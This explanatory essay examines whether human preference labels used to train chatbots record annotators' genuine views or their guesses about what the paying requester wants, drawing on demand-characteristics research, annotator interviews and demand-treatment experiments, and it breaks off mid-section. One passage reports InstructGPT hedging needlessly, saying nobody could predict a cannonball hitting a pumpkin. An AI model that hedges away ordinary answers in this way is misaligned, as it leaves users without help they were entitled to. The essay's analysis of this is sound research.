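# Detecting requester-pleasing versus genuine preference in human feedback datasets

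## What a preference label can contain

A preference label records that a person judged one AI model's response better than another, or gave a response a score. AI developers buy many of these labels to train chatbots and to compare finished models. The annotator is the person who supplies a label, and the requester is the person or organisation that commissions it, pays for it, and can accept or reject the work.

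Annotators usually work for the requester, the party that wants the judgement, and some may record what the requester seems to want rather than what they like. Developers nonetheless commonly treat preference labels as evidence of what people like. Requester-pleasing means shifting a label towards what the annotator believes the requester wants, when the task asked for the annotator's own judgement. A genuine preference is the judgement the annotator would give if the requester's wishes did not influence it. It is an open question how much of each the large datasets contain. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the main training method, asks whether professional annotators told to follow a set of preferences follow "the instructions or their innate values". Psychologists, survey researchers and experimental economists have faced versions of this question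 for decades, and much of the evidence comes from them.

### From a pair of answers to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen and paracetamol on the same day. A direct response is that it is safe for most healthy adults at the doses on the packet. A hedged response is that it depends on the person's medical history, and that a doctor or pharmacist can advise. Neither contains an error. An annotator reads both and picks one, and that choice is the label.

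According to Lambert, the requester typically hires a data vendor, and the two agree on written guidelines for judging responses, which can cover priorities and corner cases in intricate detail. Labels then arrive in weekly batches. A smaller contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks, with the first weeks spent on calibration as the requester and vendor narrow down what the requester wants. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while Anthropic's early work used eight points and no tie. For training, developers often keep only which response won.

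*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives one of the fullest published accounts of the process. It describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. Most comparisons had only one labeller because of cost. OpenAI had chosen the contractors partly for how often their rankings matched those of its own researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. The researchers also answered questions about doubtful cases in a shared chat room. So the contractors had several ways, besides the guidelines, to learn what OpenAI wanted.

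The developer uses the labels to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which response people will prefer. The usual method uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives its current form. Each response has a score r, and the chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead for A gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses with high scores, usually with a penalty for differing too much from its starting version.

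In this way, a slight bias in the labels can become a consistent tendency in the finished model. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much. Asked what happens when you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspected that this was partly because their guidelines told annotators to reward "epistemic humility". The annotators may then have favoured responses that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference. This would be a real instance of the process in the ibuprofen example, but the researchers did not test their explanation.

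On crowdwork platforms, requesters can also inspect work and refuse to pay for it. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which 94% of crowdworkers had experienced rejection or non-payment. Unclear instructions often cause the rejections, and workers have few ways to ask what the requester meant. They also tend to regard the requester as better informed. When a task is ambiguous, according to Díaz and colleagues, workers are more likely to try to judge from the requester's standpoint than to resolve the ambiguity. These findings cover crowdwork of every kind, and conditions at a single developer can be better. OpenAI's contractors could ask questions, and the 19 who answered a voluntary survey generally thought their pay was fair. Even so, annotators whose income depends on approval have a reason to guess what the requester wants.

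### Demand characteristics

Psychologists met the same problem in the laboratory. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, argued that participants treat an experiment partly as a puzzle, trying to work out its purpose and then responding in a way that supports the hypothesis. He had earlier introduced the term "demand characteristics" for the cues from which participants infer what the researcher expects, such as campus rumours, how they were recruited, the laboratory and the procedure. He remarked that even the dullest student knows to expect a change when a researcher gives the same test before and after a treatment.

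Orne's team asked some acquaintances for a favour and, when they agreed, requested five push-ups. The acquaintances asked why. Another group, who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment, typically responded to the same request by asking where. The team gave other participants about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and told them to keep working until the experimenter returned. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. Participants persisted for hours even when a card told them to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces. Afterwards, they explained the work as an endurance test or something similar.

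These groups had three or four members each, and they show obedience to a plain instruction rather than a change in judgement. An experiment by Orne and Karl Scheibe comes closer to showing such a change. Participants spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group had first signed release forms and had a red panic button within reach, as in studies of sensory deprivation. The researchers told the ten members of the other group that they were controls, and removed the button. Neither group underwent sensory deprivation. Yet on 13 of 14 measures the groups differed in the direction the researchers had predicted from the cues alone, though only 6 of the differences were significant even at the lenient 10% level.

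Orne called the participant who behaves this way the "good subject", someone who wants the study to succeed and asks at the end, "Did I ruin the experiment?" Orne observed that participants respond to cues about what the experimenter hopes for largely without being conscious of it, so an annotator could please a requester and still be sincere. Orne also observed that the cues probably work best when they are strong enough to have an effect but not obvious, since participants who become fully aware of the experimenter's hopes may lean the other way, trying to be honest.

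It is uncertain how far this applies to paid labelling. Orne explained the good subject by students' regard for science, a motive that an annotator comparing chatbot answers may lack. Pay and approval might take its place, but that would need separate evidence. *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings* (McCambridge, de Bruin and Witton, 2012) found only seven studies outside the laboratory, only one of them an experiment, with mixed results. More recently, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) concluded that the potential impact of experimenter demand is limited. That is some reason to worry less about preference data too, although an annotator who works for one requester for months has more time to read the cues, and more to lose, than someone in a single session.

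### Five reasons for one choice

Imagine five annotators who all choose the hedged answer to the ibuprofen question.

Anna thinks the hedged answer is better and would think so whoever was paying. Her label holds a genuine preference.

Ben was asked which answer he prefers. He finds the direct answer more useful, but he chooses the cautious one because he has gathered from feedback on earlier batches that the company likes caution, which makes his choice an example of requester-pleasing.

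Carla's guidelines require her to rank the more cautious answer higher on medical questions. Because she follows them faithfully, her label reflects that prescribed standard rather than her own taste.

Dev has never considered how a chatbot should handle questions about painkillers. He notices the word "doctor", remembers a relative who reacted badly to a drug, and chooses the hedged answer. If the previous question had been about patronising customer service, he might have chosen the other one. Dev has a constructed preference, which means he formed it while answering, from whatever the question brought to mind.

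A preference label can come from an annotator who has no view on the matter, even after reading both answers, and chooses one only because the form requires it. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude.

The last two ideas are old in the study of opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) applied them to preference labelling in *Position*. They cite Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers, and Paul Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people often build a preference at the moment someone asks for it. Their list of what a label may contain also includes measurement artefacts, such as a misread task, but not requester-pleasing. This omission matters because they look for genuine preferences by testing whether answers are consistent, and Ben's answers will be consistent if he keeps the same idea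 of what the company likes.

A single label can also contain more than one of these. Someone in Ewa's position has no view of her own to weigh against her guess about what the requester wants, so a slight hint may decide her answer.

### Own views and prescribed standards

Ben and Carla both set aside their own views and follow the requester's, but their tasks asked for different things. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) draws this distinction for language datasets in general. A descriptive task asks for the annotator's own view, so disagreement among annotators is part of what the researcher wants to know. A prescriptive task asks the annotator to apply the requester's standard, so disagreement is a sign that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have gaps. A social media company needs prescriptive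 labels for software that enforces its content policy, while a researcher studying how people differ over hate speech needs descriptive ones.

Röttger and colleagues illustrated the contrast by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and having each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to decide whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but had only a short definition. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.20 for the descriptive group, 0.78 for the prescriptive group and 0.15 for the control group.

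Annotators were assigned to groups at random, so the 20 with detailed guidelines are unlikely to have shared a personal view of hate speech that the other 40 lacked. The guidelines produced the agreement. Röttger and colleagues take the low agreement in the control group as a sign that annotators with little instruction apply their own views, and they add that the control and descriptive groups did not differ systematically in which posts their members disagreed about. That is plausible, but agreement would also be low if each annotator had made a different guess about what the requester meant. The annotators judged single posts, so the agreement figures do not transfer to pairs of chatbot answers, but agreement about those pairs could also come from instructions rather than shared personal views.

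Some preference datasets ask annotators to apply a set standard, and others leave the standard to the annotators. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) sorts a number of datasets on this basis. OpenAI gave the annotators for WebGPT, a model for answering factual questions, a video and detailed instructions meant to make comparisons as unambiguous as possible. Anthropic, in its early work on helpfulness and harmlessness, mostly let crowdworkers decide what those words meant. Other projects were inconsistent. Kirk and colleagues found that a 2019 OpenAI paper by Ziegler and colleagues described the evaluation of summaries as subjective and, on the same page, discussed disagreement as noise.

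The InstructGPT guidelines mix the two kinds of task in one document. In the version for final evaluations, annotators could prefer a much more helpful answer that was slightly less truthful or harmless, except in "high stakes" domains such as medical advice. An annotator who found the direct answer on ibuprofen far more helpful but slightly riskier would therefore have had to rank the hedged one higher. When labelling the training data, however, annotators were told to put helpfulness first. The same person could have followed the instructions both times and chosen the direct answer for training and the hedged answer for evaluation, without changing their opinion of either. For borderline cases in the evaluations, annotators were asked which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which is a request for a personal view.

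A developer may want its chatbot to be cautious about drugs, and annotators who apply that policy have done their job. The problem arises only when someone presents the resulting dataset as a record of people's own views. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this by stating that they had aligned the model to labellers' preferences as influenced by the instructions, the paid job and the people giving the instructions, and to their own preferences as researchers. People who use a dataset later often cannot check for such influences. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind its collection. Without the guidelines, an outsider cannot tell whether a label came from someone like Carla or someone like Ben.

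### A model of the choice

A small extension of the Bradley–Terry formula makes the problem exact. Let u be the annotator's own leaning, positive if it favours the direct answer and negative if it favours the hedged one. Let b be the annotator's belief about what the requester wants, from −1 for hedged to +1 for direct, and let λ be the weight that the annotator gives to that belief. Then

P(direct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u + λb))).

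When λ is 0, only the genuine preference affects the choice, not the requester's wishes. A negative λ would describe those of Orne's participants who lean against the requester's wishes to be honest. The table applies the formula to the ibuprofen question.

| Annotator | u | λ | b | Chooses the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans direct, ignores the requester | 0.4 | 0 | any | 60% |
| Leans direct, believes the requester wants hedging | 0.4 | 0.8 | −1 | 40% |
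| Leans hedged, ignores the requester | −0.4 | 0 | any | 40% |
| Has no view, believes the requester wants hedging | 0 | 0.8 | −1 | 31% |
| Leans direct, believes the requester wants directness | 0.4 | 0.8 | +1 | 77% |

Two of these annotators choose the direct answer 40% of the time. One privately leans towards it but defers to the requester, while the other dislikes it and does not defer. Their labels have the same distribution, so collecting more under the same conditions would only give a more precise estimate of the sum u + λb. The best-fitting difference in reward model scores is also the same for both annotators, at ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4. The last row shows a distortion that is harder to see. The requester's supposed wish matches the annotator's own leaning, which makes a mild preference look like a strong one.

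Requester-pleasing can push a 60% preference below 50% and reverse the majority, but ordinary carelessness can only weaken it. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) represents an annotator's commitment by a factor θ that multiplies the difference between the two responses. At θ = 1 the annotator follows the ordinary formula, and at θ = 0 the choice is random. Low commitment can therefore move 60% towards 50% but never below it, so with enough labels the preferred answer still comes out ahead.

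Agreement among annotators does not help either when they all share the same belief about what the requester wants. Suppose everyone has u = 0.4 and thinks the requester wants hedging. With λ at 0, two annotators make the same choice 52% of the time. With λ at 0.8, agreement is still 52%, but the majority now chooses the hedged answer. With λ at 2, 83% of choices go to the hedged answer and agreement rises to 72%. A requester who treated agreement as a sign of quality would therefore pick the labels furthest from what the annotators think. Ouyang and colleagues reported agreement of about 73% among their labellers, but we cannot tell from that figure alone how much came from common taste, the guidelines or common guesses about OpenAI. A requester who screens annotators for agreement with its researchers may also end up hiring people who preferred the hedged answer from the start (u = −0.4).

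### If no preference exists beforehand

One objection to the definition of genuine preference is that there may be no original judgement for the requester's wishes to distort. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that in many domains people have no preference before they are asked, and form a judgement from the cues and options in front of them. Some annotators in their data scored the same exchange very differently on separate occasions.

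The objection is serious for anyone who thinks of preferences as fixed quantities that annotators look up, but the counterfactual definition does not require that view. It compares how the same person would judge the same two answers to the same question with and without the influence of the requester's wishes. A judgement that Dev makes up on the spot can differ between these two situations, just as a settled conviction can. For him, u is his average leaning across the contexts in which he might meet the question. Ghafouri and colleagues accept a similar view. They argue that an annotator who chooses one response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can defensibly train on. However, the definition does not guarantee that the judgement will hold in another setting or predict what the annotator later does.

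Removing the requester's wishes leaves less behind when the rater has a non-attitude. Without those wishes, Ewa would choose at random, which is hardly a preference. The requester still influences her, since with λ at 0.8 she picks the direct answer 31% of the time instead of 50%. A study can therefore detect requester-pleasing among people who had no preference to begin with, and finding none does not show that the labels record preferences.

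Persuasion is harder to classify as requester-pleasing or genuine preference. Suppose an annotator learns from the guidelines that ibuprofen can harm people with kidney disease, and so comes to prefer the hedged answer. The requester's wish for caution led to the change, but the annotator would now give the same judgement to anyone. In the model, this changes u but not λ. A label cannot show whether the annotator was persuaded or is pleasing the requester, and an experimenter who rewrites the guidelines may change u and b together.

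A researcher also cannot observe how annotators label without any belief about what the requester wants. Orne thought it futile to imagine an experiment without demand characteristics, because people who know that a task has a purpose will form some idea of it from very slight cues. Annotators who receive no hints will still have some belief b. But a researcher can try to change that belief, or change what the annotator stands to gain by acting on it, and see whether the labels change.

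## What annotators say about whose judgement they give

The most direct way to find out whose judgement annotators give is to ask them. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) did so in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, with workers on the crowdwork platform Amazon Mechanical Turk who judged whether tweets relating to seven public figures were misogynistic hate speech. In one study, 109 workers labelled tweets and filled in questionnaires on personality and morals. In another, nine different workers were paid $15 each for interviews of about 45 minutes. They first answered questions about their earlier crowdwork, and in the second half they shared their screens and explained their decisions as they labelled. Everyone in both studies had completed more than 1,000 tasks with an approval rate above 95%, so the researchers heard only from people with a long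 record of satisfying requesters.

### Nine workers and their reasons

All nine annotators used the platform mainly for the money, and most put the task instructions ahead of their own values. P-4 said that requesters were "not looking for my opinion" and wanted their data sorted by their own guidelines. P-9 said he avoided subjective judgements because many requesters refuse to pay for batches on subjective grounds. P-8 said that a worker who ignores the instructions can lose both the payment and future work from the requester. In her words, "you follow the rules", though they did not always match her own idea of hate speech.

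Two workers also described putting their values first. P-6, a man in his sixties with more than four years on the platform, assumed that his experience was "part of what you're paying for". He left tasks that conflicted with his values and felt his standing gave him some power to take his own position. P-8, mentioned above, said that standing by her values sometimes got her into trouble but was worth it. A worker can evidently defer on one task and refuse on the next, so the model above simplifies by giving each person a single weight λ.

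In most of these comments, the workers were describing how they apply a standard that the requester has written down, as Carla does, which is not requester-pleasing. P-1 said that if he were told only to annotate hate speech, he would ask himself what he thought hate speech was, but if he were given a definition, he would use it.

Sparse instructions create more of a risk. P-4 said that she would usually feel uncomfortable with guidance as thin as that in the first part of the session. She would message the requester for more, because requesters had given her too little before and then rejected her work. She also said that past tasks had "conditioned" her to expect true hate speech to contain a call to violence, or at least to go beyond the politically incorrect. She therefore brought a belief about what requesters want to a task from someone new. If that requester had asked for her own opinion,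 her answer might have come partly from this belief. But none of the published quotations comes from a worker who knowingly gave a false opinion when a requester asked for a real one.

### Moral integrity and agreement with an expert

The 109 workers in the labelling study first sorted 15 tweets into hateful and not hateful, with little guidance. They then sorted 15 others into five categories of hate speech or "not hate speech", using definitions and examples. Hettiachchi and colleagues compared the results with reference labels. One of the team, an expert in discrimination and media law, had the final say on those labels.

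One questionnaire measured "moral integrity", meaning how much people want their actions to match their moral principles, in private as well as in public. Workers who scored higher tended to agree with the expert less (rank correlation −0.607). Hettiachchi and colleagues argue that matching the expert required workers to suppress their values. On this reading, workers who insisted on acting by their principles kept to their own view of the tweets, while others gave the requester what it wanted.

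The researchers did not measure suppression, which would require knowing what each worker privately thought of the tweets. Their explanation also fits the first half of the task badly, because the correlation was already −0.480 when workers had few instructions to obey. It strengthened only to −0.551 in the second half. Other correlations from the second half suggest different explanations.

| Trait | Correlation with agreement with the expert | Correlation with share of tweets labelled hateful |
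|---|---|---|
| Moral integrity | −0.551 | 0.614 |
| Moral self (identifying with moral values) | 0.384 | −0.360 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.381 | −0.484 |
| Agreeableness | 0.443 | −0.470 |
| Benevolent sexism (including the belief that women need protection) | −0.364 | 0.496 |

The two columns nearly mirror each other because, according to the published counts, workers called 59% of the tweets in the second half hateful, while the expert called 35% hateful. Workers who used the hate categories most therefore tended to agree with the expert least. A worker who called every tweet "not hate speech" would have agreed with the expert 65% of the time, compared with 59% for the actual workers. Agreement is therefore a poor measure of how far a worker went to meet the requester's standard.

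Careless answering could produce the same pattern. Someone clicking at random among the six options would choose a hate category 83% of the time and agree with the expert on only about 40% of tweets. The researchers excluded nine workers who failed an attention check, but some careless workers could have passed both of the only two checks. Conscientious workers agreed with the expert more and used the hate categories less, as one would expect if carelessness caused the pattern.

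Carelessness does not by itself explain why the workers who disagreed with the expert had high integrity scores, but a scoring problem might. Many questionnaires include statements that a principled person would reject, and researchers have to reverse the scores for these. Hettiachchi and colleagues do not describe how they handled this. If they left such scores unreversed, a high score would mean low integrity, and the more principled workers would be those who agreed more with the expert. This is speculation, but it would explain why moral integrity and moral self, two scales from the same questionnaire, relate to agreement with the expert in opposite ways.

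Political leaning also matters. In the second half, left-leaning workers agreed with the expert on 69% of tweets, compared with 53% for workers in the centre and 54% for those on the right. Perhaps the left-leaning workers shared the expert's view and had nothing to suppress. But politics cannot fully explain the link between integrity and agreement. The reported test statistic implies that political group accounts for about 18% of the variation in workers' agreement ranks. If politics were the only link, the correlation between integrity and agreement could be at most about 0.43 (the square root of 0.18), but it was 0.55. The researchers did not analyse the traits together, so politics may still explain part of the correlation.

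The workers with high integrity scores may instead have disagreed with the expert. P-6 said that he erred on the side of caution with borderline tweets, and other people with strong principles may do the same. They would then differ from their colleagues in u, their own leaning, and not in λ. Hettiachchi and colleagues explain the result for benevolent sexism similarly, suggesting that people who think women need protection label more tweets as hateful. The pattern for moral integrity is similar and may have the same explanation.

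The correlation is therefore weak evidence of suppression. A better test would be to ask the same workers for their own view and for a judgement by the expert's standard, then check whether the two answers differed less among workers with high integrity.

### Inside annotation companies

Many requesters hire a company instead of recruiting crowdworkers themselves. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two such companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, where annotators label images. They also conducted 24 interviews, some with managers at other companies and staff at a firm that buys labels. When asked what quality meant, people at the annotation companies said, in different words, that it meant doing what the client expects.

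One project in Buenos Aires comes close to requester-pleasing. A large prospective client asked the team to count and classify the vehicles in video from a petrol station, and let them choose the categories. It had given rival companies the same job and planned to hire the best. The team wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category, and several members worried that they did not know what the client expected. Although they were free to use their own judgement, they tried to predict the client's. Nati, a quality analyst, said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most". But a team competing for a contract has good reason to consider what the customer will find useful, and the client had not asked for anyone's opinion.

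Elisabeth, who reviewed labels at the same company, remembered being sure of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected it. She concluded that she had "been wrong all along" and did not describe this as giving in. In Sofia, annotators sorted faces by sex, age and ethnicity, using a client's list of seven ethnic groups, and told the researchers the task was easy. When the interviewer doubted that anyone could tell from a photo whether a person was over 65, an annotator called Ali said "Everything is clear!" after zooming in on the skin around the eyes.

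Interviews may miss the annotators whom the requester has influenced most, as Elisabeth and Ali illustrate. Annotators who have come to see the requester's view as correct have no conflict to report, whether the requester persuaded them or they got used to deferring.

At both companies, clients paid for labels that met their requirements, but annotators can feel pressure from a client even when they do not fear for each payment. Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, interviewed 25 annotators in India, most of whom worked for annotation companies and labelled images for self-driving vehicles. They also spoke to 10 industry experts and 12 people whose work relied on annotated data. The companies set targets, and one annotator's target rose in steps from 30 images to 65. Redoing rejected work did not count towards the target, and the annotators said they received no pay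 for extra hours. One client rejected a batch because the annotators had not separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction missing from the original guidelines. An annotator argued that the distinction was pointless where a fence kept the car away from the grass, but others dismissed the argument as laziness.

Annotators who have been through this have learned that the client's standard counts even when it is unwritten. They might apply that lesson to tasks that ask for their personal opinions, but Wang and colleagues studied object labelling, and their interviews do not show whether annotators do this.

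### The claim of performative alignment

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, calls this kind of behaviour "performative alignment". It says that in the Global South the threat of non-payment forces workers to suppress their own cultural truths and guess what the requester wants. That description is close to the definition of requester-pleasing used here, but the evidence in the review does not fully support the claim.

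The review cites three works for this claim. One is by Wang and colleagues, whose annotators described pressure from clients but mostly labelled images of roads. Another is *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), by Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada, who used task instructions, interviews and observation to study work outsourced to Venezuela and Argentina. They concluded that poverty and dependence leave workers no choice but to obey the requester's instructions. Obeying instructions is different from guessing at unstated wishes. The third is about low-income women's experiences of crowdwork. The review does not report that any of the three compared labels from workers who faced non-payment with labels from workers who did not.

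Some of the review's other claims are based on measured labels. Annotators were more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial group, and changing the demographic make-up of a "jury" of annotators changed 14% of toxicity classifications. These results show that labels depend on who the annotators are, but not that annotators hide their opinions. The review also claims that volunteers are often more accurate than paid workers, but this is based on comparisons of accuracy, not deference.

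Munir and colleagues also use "performative alignment" for the effect of cameras that monitor workers' emotions, and for companies' use of documentation tools such as CrowdWorkSheets. The term therefore does not name a single measured effect.

### From interviews to preference labels

None of these studies was about comparing chatbot answers, but the workplaces are similar. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI developers collect their data, Anthropic got its early preference labels mainly from experienced US workers on Mechanical Turk, screened for being prolific. For later models, it used outside platforms that engage and manage the workers. The early workers mostly had to decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. In that position, P-1 would have given his own view and P-4 would have looked for more guidance. But Anthropic did not filter workers by how often they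 agreed, so they may have had less reason to fear giving an unusual opinion.

Deference may also be part of the job, as it is for Carla. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) classes InstructGPT under an "extension" model, in which annotators extend the designers' own judgement. Interviewers therefore need to find out what annotators thought the task was before counting deference as a distortion.

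The interviews establish that annotators have a motive to please requesters, and suggest how it works. Workers can lose pay, time and later jobs when their work is rejected, so when the instructions don't cover a case, they look for other clues to what the requester wants. Interviews cannot show how many labels this changes. Even if every annotator deferred whenever their own preference conflicted with the requester's wishes, the share of labels changed would depend on how often such conflicts arose. It could be 5% or 40%, and the annotators could describe their motives in the same words either way. Hettiachchi and colleagues also kept the nine interviewees separate from the 109 workers in the labelling study, so nobody can check the interviewees' answers against those labels.

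Annotators may also try to please the researchers who interview them. Hettiachchi and colleagues recruited the nine workers through a paid task on Mechanical Turk, and a worker who wants to impress a requester has good reason to say that she takes instructions seriously. P-6 and P-8 may have been more candid, or they may have sensed that the researchers were interested in personal values. In Sofia, the company's founder selected the people to interview, and an informant translated for some of the others. Wang and colleagues promised each annotator about $20 however long the conversation lasted, which removed a financial reason to please the interviewer, but annotators may still have wanted to say something useful.

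## Telling annotators what the requester expects

An experiment can measure how much annotators' beliefs about what the requester wants affect their labels. In the simplest design, a researcher tells a random half of the annotators that the requester expects one kind of answer, tells the other half that the requester expects the opposite, and compares the labels. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) developed this method for economic experiments in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* and tested it on about 19,000 people. They call the statement about expectations a "demand treatment".

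### Two sentences and a range

The treatment is one sentence at the end of the instructions. In the weak form, half the participants read "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will" give more to a stranger, for example, than they normally would. The other half read that the researchers expect them to give less. In the strong form, the researchers ask for a favor, writing "You will do us a favor if you" give more, or less, than normal. Both versions of the weak sentence are honest because the prediction is only about people who read that sentence, and the researchers did expect them to follow it.

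De Quidt and colleagues want to know the "natural action", meaning what people would do if they had no wish to please the researcher. Here, that corresponds to a genuine preference. They argue that the natural action lies between the two groups' average answers.

Say a requester wants to know how many annotators prefer the direct answer on ibuprofen, and asks for their own opinion. In the model with a leaning u, a belief b and a weight λ, suppose everyone has u = 0.4 and λ = 0.8. Half of the annotators read that the requester expects direct answers, which moves b to +1, and 77% of them choose the direct answer. The other half read that the requester expects hedged answers, and 40% of them choose the direct one. The true figure, with λ at 0, is 60%, which lies between 40% and 77%, but that range is too wide to show which answer most annotators prefer.

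The treatment is more useful for separating annotators who choose the direct answer 40% of the time out of deference from those who choose it equally often but dislike direct answers (u = −0.4, λ = 0). When both groups read that the requester expects direct answers, the deferring annotators choose them 77% of the time, while the others' rate stays at 40%.

With stronger assumptions, the two groups also give a point estimate. The log-odds of choosing the direct answer are u + λ in one group and u − λ in the other, here 1.2 and −0.4. Their average, 0.4, is u, and half their difference, 0.8, is λ. This works only if the formula is right and the sentences move every annotator's belief all the way to +1 or −1. De Quidt and colleagues similarly estimated the effect of a bonus on effort by taking the midpoint between groups that had read opposite requests. This and their other corrected estimates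 were within 10% of the uncorrected one.

### When the range misses

The range depends on two assumptions. The first, monotonicity, is that people move towards what the researcher says, or at least not away from it. The second, which de Quidt and colleagues call bounding, is that the natural action lies between the two groups' averages. In their model, bounding holds if participants find the added sentence at least as informative as the cues they already had.

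They treat each cue as a signal that is correct with some probability and otherwise pure noise. Let p be that probability for the cues already in the task and q the probability for the added sentence. If the old cues point to hedging and the sentence to directness, the annotator's belief becomes

b = (q − p) / (1 − pq).

The sentence can reverse the old belief only if q is larger than p. If both point to hedging, b is −(p + q) / (1 + pq).

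Ben, for example, prefers the direct answer but has learned to expect that the company wants caution. Suppose his p is 0.9, while a single new sentence has a q of only 0.5. If he reads that the requester expects direct answers, b rises only to −0.73 and he chooses the direct answer 45% of the time. If he reads that it expects hedging, b falls to −0.97 and he chooses it 41% of the time. This range misses his true rate of 60%. It is narrow because he is so sure of what the requester wants that one sentence cannot change his mind, but it could be misread as a sign that he hardly cares what the requester wants. With a q of 0.95, the range would be 40% to 66%, which includes 60%.

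The method also assumes that the sentence does not change the natural action. That is plausible in a game about sharing a dollar, since the researcher's expectation is no reason to think a stranger deserves more. But an annotator who reads that a medical chatbot's developer expects direct answers might reasonably conclude that such answers are safe, and the gap between the groups would then reflect persuasion as well as requester-pleasing.

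Telling annotators that there are no right or wrong answers may only partly solve this problem. In an earlier version of the paper, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) treat such an instruction as another signal, that the researcher wants the natural action. Unless participants find it completely convincing, they weigh it against the other cues, so it moves them only part of the way towards their own view. Ben might read "we want your honest opinion" and still remember the feedback.

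### Eleven tasks

De Quidt and colleagues tested the treatments on 11 tasks. Participants shared money in a dictator game, played either role in an ultimatum game and a trust game, invested at known or unknown odds, chose between money now and money later, reported coin flips that nobody could check, and alternated between pressing two keys for ten minutes with or without a bonus. About 16,000 participants came from Mechanical Turk and 3,000 from a panel representative of the US population.

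The table shows the average results for five tasks, first for the group that read "more" and then for the group that read "less". The gaps are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers ordinarily differ.

| Task | Weak treatment | Gap (SD) | Strong treatment | Gap (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving part of $1 to a stranger | 38 and 32 cents | 0.24 | 43 and 25 cents | 0.69 |
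| Investing part of $1 at known odds | 52 and 47 cents | 0.16 | 55 and 37 cents | 0.53 |
| Reporting heads in 10 coin flips | 5.4 and 5.3 | 0.04 | 6.1 and 5.1 | 0.60 |
| Pressing keys for no bonus | 1,324 and 1,372 points | −0.06 | 1,620 and 1,020 points | 0.78 |
| Pressing keys for a bonus | 1,936 and 1,876 points | 0.08 | 1,968 and 1,796 points | 0.23 |

Across all 11 tasks, the gap averaged 0.13 SD for the weak treatment and about 0.6 SD for the strong one. All the strong gaps were clearly different from zero, but only three of the weak ones were. These figures compare two groups pushed in opposite directions, so each group differs less from unprompted behaviour, on average by about half the gap if the two pushes work equally well.

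De Quidt and colleagues think the weak sentence gives people more information than the cues in a typical experiment, so they read 0.13 as a sign that ordinary demand effects are modest. Nobody can test this directly, because the natural action is unobserved. They compared their results with five dictator-game studies that had changed participants' anonymity or the presence of a foreign observer. Those changes lowered giving by about 21% on average, compared with 17% for the weak sentence and 42% for the strong one. The weak range would have been slightly too narrow for the average study of this kind, although anonymity can also affect giving for other reasons.

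One standard deviation on the scale of the choice formula is about 1.81 units of log-odds, so the gap of 1.6 in the ibuprofen example is 0.88 SD, larger than the average gap for even the strong treatment. If annotators responded as people did on average to the weak treatment, λ would be about 0.12 and the range would run from 57% to 63%. With the average response to the strong treatment, the range would run from 46% to 72%, so an outright request could still reverse the majority.

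### Cues that changed beliefs

A small response could mean that people don't care what the researcher wants, or that they never took in the statement telling them. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, separated the two by asking participants what they thought the hypothesis was. They ran three preregistered experiments with 2,252 experienced participants on Prolific, a research recruitment platform, and added a control group that read no statement.

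Their first experiment repeated the dictator game with de Quidt and colleagues' weak sentence. Of the people who read that the researchers expected more giving, 57% thought the hypothesis was that participants would give a large share, compared with 14% of the control group and 7% of those who read the opposite sentence. But the three groups gave almost the same amounts, at 35, 32 and 31 cents, and neither treated group differed significantly from the control.

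In the second experiment, participants imagined being a vet who infects animals with diseases for research that will save more animals later, and decided whether to quit. The sentences again changed beliefs, with 85% of one group and 32% of the other thinking the researchers expected people to quit. In those groups, 58% and 53% respectively chose to quit, compared with 55% of the control group.

The third experiment used a sham treatment. Participants saw a small photo of a politician from their own side for 16 milliseconds at a time, probably too briefly to change anyone's attitudes, and read that the images would increase, decrease or not affect their warmth towards liberals or conservatives. Each group's average warmth changed by less than a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale.

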